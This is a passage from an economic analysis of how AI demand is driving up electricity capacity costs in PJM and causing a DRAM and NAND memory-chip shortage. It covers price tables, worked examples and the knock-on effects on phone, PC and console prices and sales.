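The shortfall may be shrinking. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large new customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If PJM had bought the full amount in October, as it first planned, it could have committed customers to paying up to $1.25 billion a year for capacity not needed in 2028/29 under the new forecasts. The plants might still have been useful later, since PJM expects data-centre demand to grow by up to 70 GW by 2038.

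### The market monitor's alternative

Monitoring Analytics objected in June that PJM's design left other customers with the final risk if a data centre or new power plant failed to appear. The firm's own design would exclude every data centre not running by 1 June 2026 from the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30. New data centres of 5 MW or more would have to sign 15-year contracts with new power plants, either directly or through a separate auction. Those without contracts would face power cuts.

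The plant would have to be in the same part of the grid and match the data centre's use hour by hour, so solar panels would need batteries to qualify. The data centre and the plant would settle any difference between the contract price and the market price themselves. If the contract price was $500 per megawatt-day and the ordinary auction paid the plant $300, the data centre would pay the other $200. If the auction paid $600, the plant would pay the data centre $100. Other customers would not be liable if either side failed.

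Of all the PJM proposals, this one goes furthest towards making data centres pay for what they add. It would also slow them down, because new plants in PJM have historically taken about eight years to open. PJM has already held the 2028/29 auction with forecast data centres included, so the proposal could now protect customers only in later years. The monitor argues that the proposal is within federal authority, because the duty would fall on electricity suppliers under an agreement that FERC already oversees. In October, however, FERC rejected PJM's own rules on bringing new capacity, which makes that less certain.

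### What states can do

States set retail rates and decide where power plants can go, while FERC regulates the wholesale market, so each side can block the other. FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan partly for intruding on the states' authority. New Jersey tried to get around PJM's auction by arranging its own contracts for new plants, but a federal court ended the scheme, as Lahvis and colleagues recount.

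Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 stays within the state's authority. It requires the state's utility commission to put data centres using more than 20 MW in a separate class, with rates that reflect the cost of serving them. These data centres must sign contracts of at least ten years and commit to minimum payments. Because Oregon's large utilities own power plants, the commission can decide who pays for new plants as well as wires. New Jersey's utilities, however, have to buy their capacity through PJM's market, so the state can decide which of its customers bear the cost but can't undo the effect of Virginia's data centres on the auction price. Lahvis and colleagues recommend putting the costs and risks of serving data centres on data centres, and say New Jersey will begin many such reforms under a law it passed in 2026.

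None of these measures deals directly with energy prices. Even a data centre that brings its own gas plant burns gas that other power plants and households want to buy, and no tariff charges it for that.

### The companies' case

The technology companies agree that they should pay for what they use, and seven of them have signed a pledge to do so. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) calls for much the same. The companies argue that they already pay for what they use, and E3's studies give them some support. Utilities add that large customers help to cover the grid's fixed costs, which is a benefit where there is spare capacity. Minimum payments set too high could drive away customers who would have lowered everyone's bills.

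There is also a reasonable objection to treating new customers differently from old ones, because every user contributes to the price in a shortage. A steelworks that has run for 50 years adds as much to the peak as a new data centre of the same size, yet only the data centre would have to provide a power plant or accept power cuts. Existing customers have no obvious right to power from the cheapest plants just because they came first. FERC's concern about discrimination gives this objection some legal weight.

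Consumer advocates answer that data centres are unusually large and that their developers can manage the risk better than households can. A single site can request as much power as 800,000 homes use, and the company behind it decides when and where to build and whether to finish. Households can't predict those decisions or insure themselves against them. This argument supports minimum payments and collateral more strongly than it supports cutting data centres off first when power is short, because it applies even where the grid has plenty of power.

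## Why has AI made ordinary memory chips scarce?

Phone makers, computer makers and cloud companies all buy memory chips from the same few manufacturers in one worldwide market, and no regulator decides who pays for a shortage. Large buyers agree on a contract price with these manufacturers for a month or a quarter at a time. The contract price of ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers, rose about fivefold between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

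Manufacturers had moved part of their production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips, which left less capacity for ordinary memory. AI companies then began buying huge amounts of ordinary memory as well, and by late 2026 these purchases were probably the larger cause of the shortage.

### How DRAM, HBM and NAND compete

Chipmakers build memory on wafers, thin discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines in a clean room add, pattern and etch one microscopic layer after another. Each wafer takes around three months to finish and yields hundreds of chips. Makers count their output in bits rather than wafers, because a wafer with smaller memory cells stores more.

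DRAM holds each bit as a charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives (SSDs), traps the charge, which stays when the power is off. The two are made in different sequences of steps, so a maker can't quickly switch a production line between them. But Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make both, and they can re-equip a clean room to make one instead of the other. In *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*, the market-research firm TrendForce expects part of the growth in DRAM production in 2026 and 2027 to come from clean-room space now used for other products.

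HBM competes with ordinary DRAM much more directly, because it is made of DRAM. The maker runs thousands of vertical connections through a set of DRAM chips, often 8 or 12, and bonds the chips into a stack. The stack delivers data many times faster than an ordinary memory module. But the connections take up space that could have stored data, and one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack.

HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to S&P Global's (2026) summary of remarks by Manish Bhatia of Micron. Each bit of HBM therefore displaces at least three bits of ordinary memory, and Bhatia said the ratio is rising with each generation.

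### Moving a tenth of a factory to HBM

Suppose a factory makes 100 units of ordinary DRAM a month, and its owner moves a tenth of the wafers to HBM.

| Case | Ordinary DRAM | HBM | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wafers make ordinary DRAM | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A tenth of wafers make HBM, ratio 3 to 1 | 90 | 3.3 | 93.3 |
| A tenth of wafers make HBM, ratio 4 to 1 | 90 | 2.5 | 92.5 |
| AI companies want 10 units of HBM, ratio 3 to 1 | 70 | 10 | 80 |

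If a factory moves 10% of its wafers to HBM, its supply of ordinary memory falls by 10%, whatever the ratio. The ratio determines how much HBM those wafers yield, and so how many the factory must move to fill an order. Journalists sometimes confuse the ratio with the fall in supply. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, writes that redirecting capacity to AI memory removes about three times that amount from the supply for PCs and phones. That is true if the amount is measured in bits of HBM, but not if it is measured in wafers.

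A 10% cut in supply can raise the price by much more than 10%. If buyers reduce their purchases by only 2% each time the price rises 10%, it takes five rises to bring demand down by about 10%, and the price ends up about 60% higher. Memory is a small part of the cost of most products and nothing can replace it, so buyers probably do cut back only a little at first.

In September 2025, before prices rose sharply, TrendForce found that the three largest memory makers were already giving most of their advanced capacity to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and high-end server memory, which crowded out memory for PCs, phones and consumer goods (*DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25*, 2025).

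### AI servers need ordinary memory too

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) can't explain most of the 2026 shortage. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because sales of ordinary memory grew faster, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

Demand for ordinary memory rose because companies changed how they use AI. Training a large model relies mostly on AI processors and their HBM. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also run a lot of ordinary software on general-purpose servers with standard memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) identified this shift in October. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) reports that by early 2026 cloud companies were prioritising general-purpose servers over specialised AI servers.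 AI servers also use LPDDR, the low-power DRAM designed for phones, so phone makers now compete with AI server makers for it.

A wafer now earns more as ordinary DRAM than as HBM. MS Hwang of Counterpoint estimated in October 2026 that DRAM cost about $2 per gigabit, up from 20–30 cents, and that the newest HBM was heading towards $4. At those prices, a wafer that yields 15,000 gigabits of ordinary DRAM would earn $30,000, while the same wafer would yield at most 5,000 gigabits of HBM, worth $20,000. HBM would have to sell for at least $6 per gigabit to match ordinary DRAM, but *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives TrendForce's range for 2027 as only $3–5.50.

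TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) forecast that DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, would become more profitable than HBM during 2026. However, contracts still commit many wafers to HBM. Micron, for example, had allocated all its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025. HBM prices will probably rise as those contracts are renewed, and Counterpoint expects a sharp increase in 2027, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*.

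Cloud companies have been more willing than other customers to accept higher prices, and TrendForce found that the others then followed to secure supplies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory of both kinds will take up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure looks too high. TrendForce expected total spending to grow by 50%, so a 68% share would require these companies to more than double their memory spending. TrendForce has since cut its forecasts for the whole memory market and now expects it to grow by about 56%.

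### How far prices have risen

DRAM was cheap at the start of 2025, and its price was still falling. Prices began rising in the second quarter, when phone makers, PC makers and cloud companies all bought more and DRAM makers ran down their stocks, according to I-Connect007's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%*.

TrendForce underestimated the rise several times. It first forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025, then raised the forecast to 18–23%, and by late November to 45–50% (SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025)). For the first quarter of 2026, it raised its forecast from 55–60% to 90–95% (TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026)), and the actual increase was 93–98%.

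The table compounds the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges. The figures come from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) for the second quarter, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) for the third, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) for the fourth.

| Quarter | Change in ordinary DRAM contract price | Price level (third quarter of 2025 = 100) | Basis |
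|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | 150 | Forecast during the quarter |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | 290 | Survey result |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | 460 | Forecast |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | 530 | Forecast |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | 600 | Forecast |
| Q4 2027 | Four rises of 0–10% each | 720 | Forecast |

Counterpoint's revenue figures offer a separate check. It found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $200 billion, up 369% on the year, while shipments rose by only about 4%. Revenue is price times quantity, so the average price rose by a factor of:

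4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5

Counterpoint puts that average at $1.90 per gigabit, which implies about 42 cents a year earlier. TechRadar's wording leaves it unclear whether shipments grew 4% over the year or since the previous quarter, but even if they had grown 15% over the year, the average price would still be about 4.1 times its level a year earlier. The increase is smaller than in TrendForce's series at least partly because Counterpoint's average includes HBM, whose price fell over the year to mid-2026.

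The price of PC memory has risen more than the average. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or $3 per gigabit. The largest buyers, many of them cloud companies, have contracts that limit price rises, which probably explains some of the gap between $3 and the $1.90 average.

NAND prices have also risen, though by less. Based on TrendForce's quarterly figures, they were about 3.4 times as high at the end of 2026 as a year earlier.

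### Why supply has been slow to respond

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron earned 88% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The market therefore depends on a few companies' investment decisions, and many of the decisions that affect today's supply were made during a slump. When phone and computer sales fell in 2022 and 2023, all three companies lost money on memory and cut production, and SK hynix cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Factories postponed in 2023 might otherwise be opening now.

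Memory makers also had little warning of how large demand would be. In late 2025, Counterpoint expected the memory market to double to over $400 billion in 2026 (Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*). TrendForce's latest figures imply about $1 trillion. Most of the error came from underestimating prices, but a manufacturer planning a factory around the earlier forecast would have had much less reason to build quickly.

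Without new buildings, memory makers are starting only slightly more wafers, and they mostly raise output by moving to newer processes that fit more bits on each one. On Micron's call with analysts after its fiscal third quarter of 2026, one speaker said that process upgrades are slower or deliver less than they used to, and that HBM is also "soaking up more wafers."

Long-term contracts reserve much of the output for AI customers. SK hynix told investors in October that it had in effect sold all its DRAM and HBM output until 2029, counting contracts still under negotiation, and that signed contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Kwon (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*).

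Such contracts concentrate the shortage on buyers without them. Suppose half of a factory's 100 units go to customers whose fixed prices give them no reason to cut back. If AI companies then want 10 more units, those must come from the other 50, so the remaining buyers lose a fifth of their supply. If they cut back as little in response to higher prices as in the earlier example, the price they pay nearly triples instead of rising by 60%. In *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), TrendForce expected this pattern from the third quarter of 2026, with prices rising mainly for customers without contracts and for extra purchases by those with them. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects new contracts to worsen the imbalance in 2027.

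The contracts may eventually help other buyers. A maker that has sold several years of output in advance can build a factory with less fear of another slump, and TrendForce reports that makers are negotiating contracts partly to support expansion.

### When could the shortage end?

Samsung's finance chief said in July 2026 that memory shortages would probably deepen in 2027 and that supply would stay tight through 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026). Samsung repeated the 2028 date in October. Samsung is negotiating multi-year contracts, so it benefits if customers expect shortages to last, but independent forecasts are not much more hopeful. Deloitte expects no meaningful new factory capacity until 2029 or 2030, according to Rojas.

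TrendForce expects DRAM to remain short in 2027, but expects quarterly price rises to shrink to 0–5% in the second half. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of the year. Even then, ordinary DRAM would cost about seven times as much as in the third quarter of 2025.

All three big makers are starting to bring new factories online, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). This is compatible with Deloitte's later date, because a factory opens with a few machines and takes a year or more to fill. TrendForce estimated in July that the supply of server memory modules would grow by only 15–20% in 2027, much more slowly than shipments of the processors they work with.

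The Chinese maker CXMT is the most likely source of additional DRAM. Its revenue doubled in the second quarter of 2026, and its share of the world market rose from 7.6% to 9.5%. But if CXMT increased its output by half, world supply would grow by only about 5%, assuming its share of output is close to its share of revenue. US export controls also limit which chipmaking tools it can buy. CXMT, too, is selling more where prices are higher, and now earns more from servers than from phones (TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis*).

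Chinese production already matters more for NAND, where YMTC shipped 14% of the world total in the second quarter, behind only Samsung and SK hynix. TrendForce expects total NAND output to grow by 25–30% in 2027 and contract prices to fall from the first quarter (Kwon, 2026, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*). Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders for server drives because they couldn't get enough AI processors, held large inventories and were slow to earn money from AI. Some also cut orders for server DRAM, but North American companies quickly bought that supply.

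The NAND forecast changed within weeks, and the DRAM forecast could change as quickly if North American demand weakened. The first signs of this are small. In late November the average spot price (for immediate delivery) of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip slipped 0.7% to $60.33, still well above September's contract price of $48.

### Is AI really the cause?

Memory has always gone through booms and slumps, and this boom began like earlier ones. Prices were low after a slump had cut investment, and older products became scarce first. Counterpoint traces the rise to the first half of 2025, when makers stopped producing DDR4, the previous generation of DRAM. Rojas reports that the price of a common DDR4 chip for PCs rose for 19 months in a row, so the first rise was in April 2025. By October 2026 it cost $27.50 for 8 gigabits, or $3.44 per gigabit, more than the newer and faster DDR5. AI demand is probably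 not the only cause, since AI servers mostly use newer memory.

But an ordinary boom needs buyers, and shipments of phones and PCs had fallen by about 20%, partly because of high prices. Makers still shipped slightly more memory in total, so more of it must have gone into servers. The average price is also nearly double the 2018 peak of about $1 per gigabit, although that older figure covers only server modules. The ordinary cycle helps explain why prices started rising in 2025, but it can't account for a fivefold increase.

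Stockpiling has made the shortage worse. US cloud companies accumulated DRAM in the second quarter of 2026 because they lacked the processors to build servers with it. PC makers were buying ahead for 2027, and phone makers held 12–14 weeks of memory by August, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*. If buyers raise their stocks from 8 weeks of use to 13 over six months, they must buy about 19% more than they use. That is a large addition when supply is barely growing, but buyers will purchase less than they use when they run the stocks down. Stockpiling is therefore the best reason to think prices could fall sooner than memory makers predict. But these buyers were preparing for a shortage they expected AI to cause, so stockpiling isn't fully separate from AI as an explanation.

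The makers could also be holding supply back. In spring 2026 TrendForce said they were limiting supplies of SSDs for PCs to keep prices up, and in July it reported "disciplined production cuts" in older kinds of DRAM. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. This probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts, since the makers' total output was still growing in the third quarter. The industry's history gives some grounds for suspicion, since Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices in the United States.

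However, the makers' own stocks were at historic lows in mid-2026, so they were not hoarding finished chips. They were prioritising memory for servers because it was more profitable. They may also be expanding more slowly than they could, because each of the three knows that too many factories would lower the price of everything it sells. The price data can't distinguish this motive from caution after the last slump. Either way, limiting expansion is so profitable only because AI companies keep buying at higher prices.

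### Other parts in short supply

Graphics cards for games use a separate type of memory called GDDR. Demand for it weakened in 2026 as laptop sales fell, but its price still rose because memory makers moved capacity to other products. AI is therefore an indirect cause of the higher price, even for cards that AI companies don't want.

Server processors (CPUs) also ran short. TrendForce links much of the demand for general-purpose servers to AI agents, but its figures don't divide the CPU shortage between AI and other causes. It expected CPU supply to improve gradually from the second half of 2026 through 2027. More processors could make memory scarcer, because cloud companies could then assemble more servers that need it.

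AI is a clearer cause of the shortage of storage drives. TrendForce expected demand for server SSDs, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% in 2026 as cloud companies built systems to run AI models. In the spring, phone storage chips were the scarcest kind of NAND because they share production capacity with server drives and earn makers much less. By the third quarter, phone makers had cut their orders and these chips were easier to get. SSDs also need some DRAM, and in mid-2026 the DRAM shortage was limiting supplies of certain small, fast server drives.

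## How much of the chip shortage reaches buyers of phones, computers and consoles?

Phone and computer makers appear to have passed most of the extra cost of memory on to their customers. The cheapest devices are the most exposed in percentage terms, and makers have stopped selling many of them. The market-research firm IDC expects companies to ship a quarter fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025.

### Memory's share of the cost

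A device's bill of materials (BOM) is the total cost of its parts. Memory's share of it usually includes both DRAM and NAND, which stores photos and apps. The phone figures below are Counterpoint Research's, taken from Baburajan (2026), *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*, and from *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure*. The PC figures come from the research firm Gartner (2026).

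| Device | Memory's share of parts cost | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Low-end phones | 20% (third quarter of 2025) | 54% (late 2026) |
| Mid-range phones ($400–600 wholesale) | 25% (first quarter of 2026) | Nearly 50% (late 2026) |
| PCs | 16% (2025) | 23% (peak forecast in February 2026) |

The low-end figures imply that memory now costs several times what it did in 2025. Suppose a cheap phone had $100 of parts in 2025, including $20 of memory. If the other parts still cost $80, memory has to cost about $94 to make up 54% of the total, which brings the total to $174. Other estimates are close to this. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) estimates that memory costs rose about 350% in a year, to 4.5 times the old price. Choi (2026), an analyst at Counterpoint, found that the parts of low-end phones cost 70% more in the second quarter of 2026 than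 a year earlier.

Some estimates of memory's share of the parts cost are higher still. *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* (Killian, 2026) reported up to 64% for cheaper phones in July, and IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) gave over 65% for the low end in August. Both probably cover even cheaper phones than Counterpoint's estimate does. IDC's figure, combined with its estimate that memory costs had nearly quadrupled by then, implies that memory was already about a third of the parts cost before prices rose.

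Gartner's 23% for PCs now looks much too low. Memory would reach that share if the memory in a PC cost only 57% more than in 2025, but the contract price of PC memory has risen more than fivefold. If the memory in a PC cost four times as much as in 2025 and nothing else changed, its share would be 43%.

Premium phones are affected too. In the second quarter, the parts of a premium phone cost nearly 50% more than a year earlier, and DRAM had overtaken the main processor as the most expensive part, according to Counterpoint Research. That estimate is for a phone with 16 gigabytes (GB) of DRAM and 512 GB of storage, a lot even for a flagship. Memory was only a little over 10% of the parts cost of an iPhone 17 Pro Max in 2025, according to Counterpoint figures in MacTech (2026).

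### Four ways a maker can respond

When memory prices rise, a device maker can raise its own price, fit less memory, accept a lower profit or stop selling the device. Its options depend mostly on how much profit it was making. The table compares two hypothetical phones when the price of memory triples. Before the increase, the maker earns $10 on each $200 phone and $300 on each $1,000 phone.

| | $200 phone | $1,000 phone |
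|---|---|---|
| Cost of its memory | $25 rises to $75 | $60 rises to $180 |
| New price if the maker passes on the whole increase | $250 (25% more) | $1,120 (12% more) |
| Profit if the maker changes nothing | Loss of $40 | $180 |
| Profit if it keeps the price and fits a third less memory | Loss of $15 | $240 |

The maker of the $1,000 phone can choose any of the four options. It can even leave everything as it is for a year, hoping to win customers from competitors that have raised their prices. The maker of the $200 phone loses money unless it raises the price. If its customers won't pay $250, it has to drop the model.

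A tripling in price was realistic for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint expected phone DRAM to cost nearly three times as much in the second quarter as in the third quarter of 2025, according to ICT Business' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026*. By October, IDC's figure was 4.5 times. If phone makers passed that whole increase on to buyers, the cheap phone would cost about $88 (44%) more and the expensive one $210 (21%) more.

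Buyers can also pay more than the extra cost, because shops usually add a percentage to their own cost, and most countries charge sales tax as a percentage of the price. If a shop adds 20% and the tax is 20%, a $50 increase in the maker's price becomes $72 at the till. Competition may stop shops from applying their usual margin to the whole increase, but the tax still applies.

### What has happened to phone prices

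Some Android brands raised prices by 10–20% across their ranges in January 2026, ICT Business reports. Counterpoint Research (2026) describes repeated increases in the second quarter, particularly on cheap and mid-range phones, and the starting prices of premium phones also began to rise. Apple sold a record number of phones for a second quarter, partly because buyers expected its prices to go up. Counterpoint now cites Apple's prices as one reason it expects limited iPhone sales in the next year, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026).

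Buyers of flagship phones seem to have paid for nearly all of the increase in chip costs. In *Q2 Smartphone Memory Prices Up Over 80% QoQ* (2026), SMM expects gross margins on these phones to be only slightly below those of 2025 after makers raise prices. On cheaper phones, Counterpoint warns of shrinking margins and possible losses even after makers adjust their product lines. Low-end makers therefore absorb more of the increase on each phone they sell, but their customers still face the larger percentage rise in price.

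IDC expects the average phone to cost $586 in 2026, 28.7% more than in 2025, and $682 in 2027, up another 16.5%. These figures overstate the price increase for any particular phone. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average also rises when cheap phones disappear, even if the remaining phones' prices don't change.

We can estimate from IDC's figures how much the shift away from cheap phones raises the average price. Companies shipped about 1.27 billion phones in 2025 at an average of $455, and 533 million of them cost less than $200. IDC expects shipments of 953 million in 2027, with only about 180 million under $200. If the phones under $200 cost $130 on average in 2025, the others cost about $690. At those same prices, the 2027 mix would average about $585. The change in mix would therefore explain about $130 of the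 $227 increase in the average price between 2025 and 2027, or more than half.

The true share is smaller, because a phone whose price rose from $180 to $230 counts here as one fewer phone under $200 and one more above it. IDC's figures suggest there are many such phones. It expects sales to fall by 353 million for phones under $200 but by only 314 million overall, which implies that about 39 million more phones will sell above $200 than in 2025. Some of their buyers will have chosen a better phone, and others will be paying more for much the same one.

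Apple's first folding phone also raises the average phone price. IDC puts its average price above $2,550 and expects Apple to sell roughly 40% of the 27 million or so folding phones sold in 2027, or about 11 million. If those buyers would otherwise have bought a $1,000 phone, the average across all phones rises by about $18 for reasons that have little to do with memory.

IDC forecasts that the big phone brands will raise prices by 10–30% across their ranges in 2027 to protect their margins. In August it had expected the average phone price to rise by only about 7% that year (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*).

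Memory is only one reason for the increases. Processors and the small capacitors on circuit boards have also become more expensive, and flagship phones are moving to processors that cost more to make. Exchange rates matter too, because makers buy most components in dollars. If a $200 phone goes up to $250 and the buyer's currency loses 10% of its value against the dollar, the local price rises by 39% instead of 25%. This makes it hard to tell how much of a price increase in a single country is due to memory.

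### Computers and memory kits

Lenovo, Dell, HP, Acer and ASUS warned customers to expect PC prices to rise by 15–20%, according to a December 2025 IDC report summarised in *AI's Hunger For Memory Chips Could Shrink Smartphone and PC Sales*. Later figures were higher. Faisal reports IDC's estimate that the average PC would cost 34.8% more in the fourth quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Prices of Windows laptops sold through North American distributors had risen by 60%.

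The 60% is plausible for an ordinary laptop. A laptop with 16 GB of DRAM needs eight standard 16-gigabit chips, which cost about $70 at the October 2025 contract price and about $384 at the September 2026 price. The extra $314 would be 45% of the price of a $700 laptop, before counting a more expensive storage drive. Apple and the biggest Windows brands probably pay less for memory because their contracts limit price rises, which would help explain why the average PC price rose by less.

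Laptops with 16 GB of memory still sold for under $500 in some holiday sales in late 2026, but IDC thinks such deals are very unlikely to return in late 2027. Makers could hardly sell a laptop at that price if its DRAM cost $384, so they must have paid much less, either because they bought the memory before the largest price increases or because an old contract was still running. Shop prices therefore lag behind memory prices, and some of the 2026 increase hasn't yet reached buyers.

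People who buy memory on its own have seen the increase most directly. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in August 2026 that the price of a 16 GB module at a Hong Kong computer shop had risen from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500, or from roughly $40–50 to $190. Hong Kong charges no tariffs on electronics and ties its currency to the US dollar, so neither tariffs nor exchange rates can explain the increase.

Not every computer has become more expensive. IDC raised its notebook forecast because Apple's lower-cost MacBook Neo sold well, according to AppleInsider. A company with large margins in other parts of its business can choose to sell a cheap computer during a shortage while its competitors withdraw theirs.

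### Consoles

Console makers have fewer options because games are written for a fixed amount of memory. They can't sell a PlayStation 5 or an Xbox Series X with 12 GB instead of 16, so they can only raise the price or accept a lower profit. They often sell consoles at little or no profit and earn their money from games, which gives them a reason to absorb part of a cost increase that a phone maker would pass on.

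Some of the best-known price rises came when contract prices for memory had barely begun to climb, so memory can't explain them. In the United States, Microsoft raised the price of the Xbox Series X from $500 to $600 in May 2025 and to $650 in October, and Sony raised the price of the PlayStation 5 by $50 in August. Tariffs are a much better explanation, since Microsoft's October increase applied only to the United States.

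Memory could have a larger effect than those increases. At Counterpoint's average DRAM prices, 16 GB cost about $54 in the third quarter of 2025 and $243 a year later. The extra $189 would be 34% of the price of a $550 console. This is only a rough guide, because consoles use graphics memory, whose price differs from the average, and a console maker may have agreed its memory price years ahead.

### Less memory and fewer cheap models

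Device makers can raise prices indirectly by charging the same for a device with less memory, which may feel slow sooner. In February, IDC expected that a phone with 12 GB of working memory (DRAM) and 256 GB of storage might return with 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price, according to Tiger Brokers' *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*. IDC expected similar cuts in the basic versions of PCs. If the original phone had $40 of DRAM and $20 of storage, and both tripled in price, the maker's costs would rise by $50 for the smaller version instead of $120 for the original.

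Phone memory had long been increasing. According to Counterpoint, the average phone sold in December 2025 had 8.4 GB of DRAM, up from 7.4 GB a year earlier, but makers have since shifted their focus from improving specifications to protecting their margins.

Cheap phones have little memory left to remove. Their makers have instead repackaged older models or gone back to 4G versions to stay under $200, according to IDC. 황 (2026) reports in *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑* that some smaller makers are considering recycled or lower-grade memory. Cheap phones also tend to use LPDDR4, an older type of DRAM whose supply has shrunk faster than Counterpoint expected.

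Counterpoint's November report describes makers dropping the versions with the least memory, which raises both the minimum specification and the minimum price. Makers can do this while fitting less memory in other models. For example, a maker could give its $600 phone less memory and also drop the smallest version of its $150 phone because that version is unprofitable.

IDC counted 173 million phones under $100 in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments of these phones fell by almost 60% from a year earlier, and US sales fell by 64%, according to TechSpot's *The memory crisis is killing off sub-$100 smartphones* (2026). IDC already thought in February that phones under $100 had become permanently uneconomical (Popal and Jeronimo, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*, 2026). But prices in this market have always gone up and down, so the change may not be permanent. If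 memory became cheap again, some maker would probably want those customers back. It would need to order parts, book a production run and persuade shops to stock the phones, though, so the cheapest models could take a while to return.

Gartner expects something similar in computers, with PCs under $500 gone by 2028.

### How far sales will fall

IDC published its latest forecasts on 2 December 2026. In the table, the average phone price and the number of PCs for 2025 are worked out from IDC's growth rates.

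| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Phone shipments would fall by 14% in 2026 and by 12.6% in 2027, to below a billion for the first time since 2012. PC shipments would fall by 13.9% and then 11.2%, to their lowest since 2005, and the average PC price would rise another 15.7% in 2027. Buyers would spend $650 billion on phones in 2027, about $73 billion more than in 2025, but get 314 million fewer phones.

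IDC has revised its 2027 forecast several times. In February it expected phone shipments to grow by 1.9% that year, but by May it expected a fall of 1.1% (IDC, 2026). The new forecast is 72 million phones lower than the one from August. Counterpoint's 2026 forecast is close to IDC's, but it expects a fall of only 6% in 2027, which would leave the market at a little over a billion phones. The two firms agree that cheap phones will be worst affected, which is a safer conclusion than either firm's forecast of total shipments.

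Shipments also differ from sales, because they count devices sent to shops and distributors. PC shipments grew by 3% in the first quarter of 2026 as people bought ahead of price rises, then fell by 4.9% in the second. Revenue still rose in the second quarter because makers raised prices, according to Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) in *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow*. Some phone makers increased production in late 2026 because they expected parts to be even scarcer in 2027. If they can't sell those phones, the 2026 shipment total will make the year look better than it was, and 2027 will look worse.

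Phone sales fall because some people decide that a phone isn't worth the new price, and because others would still buy a $150 phone but can't find one. Shipment figures don't separate these groups. Factories that assemble phones for Android brands have been cutting capacity after losing orders, which suggests that the second group is large.

Most people who don't buy a new phone keep the old one. IDC saw this in the third quarter of 2026, when shipments fell by 22%, the largest quarterly fall it has recorded. Others buy a refurbished or second-hand phone, which IDC's totals leave out. People can also repair their old phone, and a new battery costs far less than a new phone. Gartner expected buyers of basic phones to leave the market five times as fast as buyers of premium ones.

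These people are also worse off because of the shortage, although they don't pay a higher price. Like the buyers who gave up units in the opening worked example, they lose the benefit of a purchase they would otherwise have made. Someone who keeps a phone for a fifth year may have a weak battery and no more security updates. Second-hand phones may also become more expensive, because more people want them and fewer people are trading in old phones.

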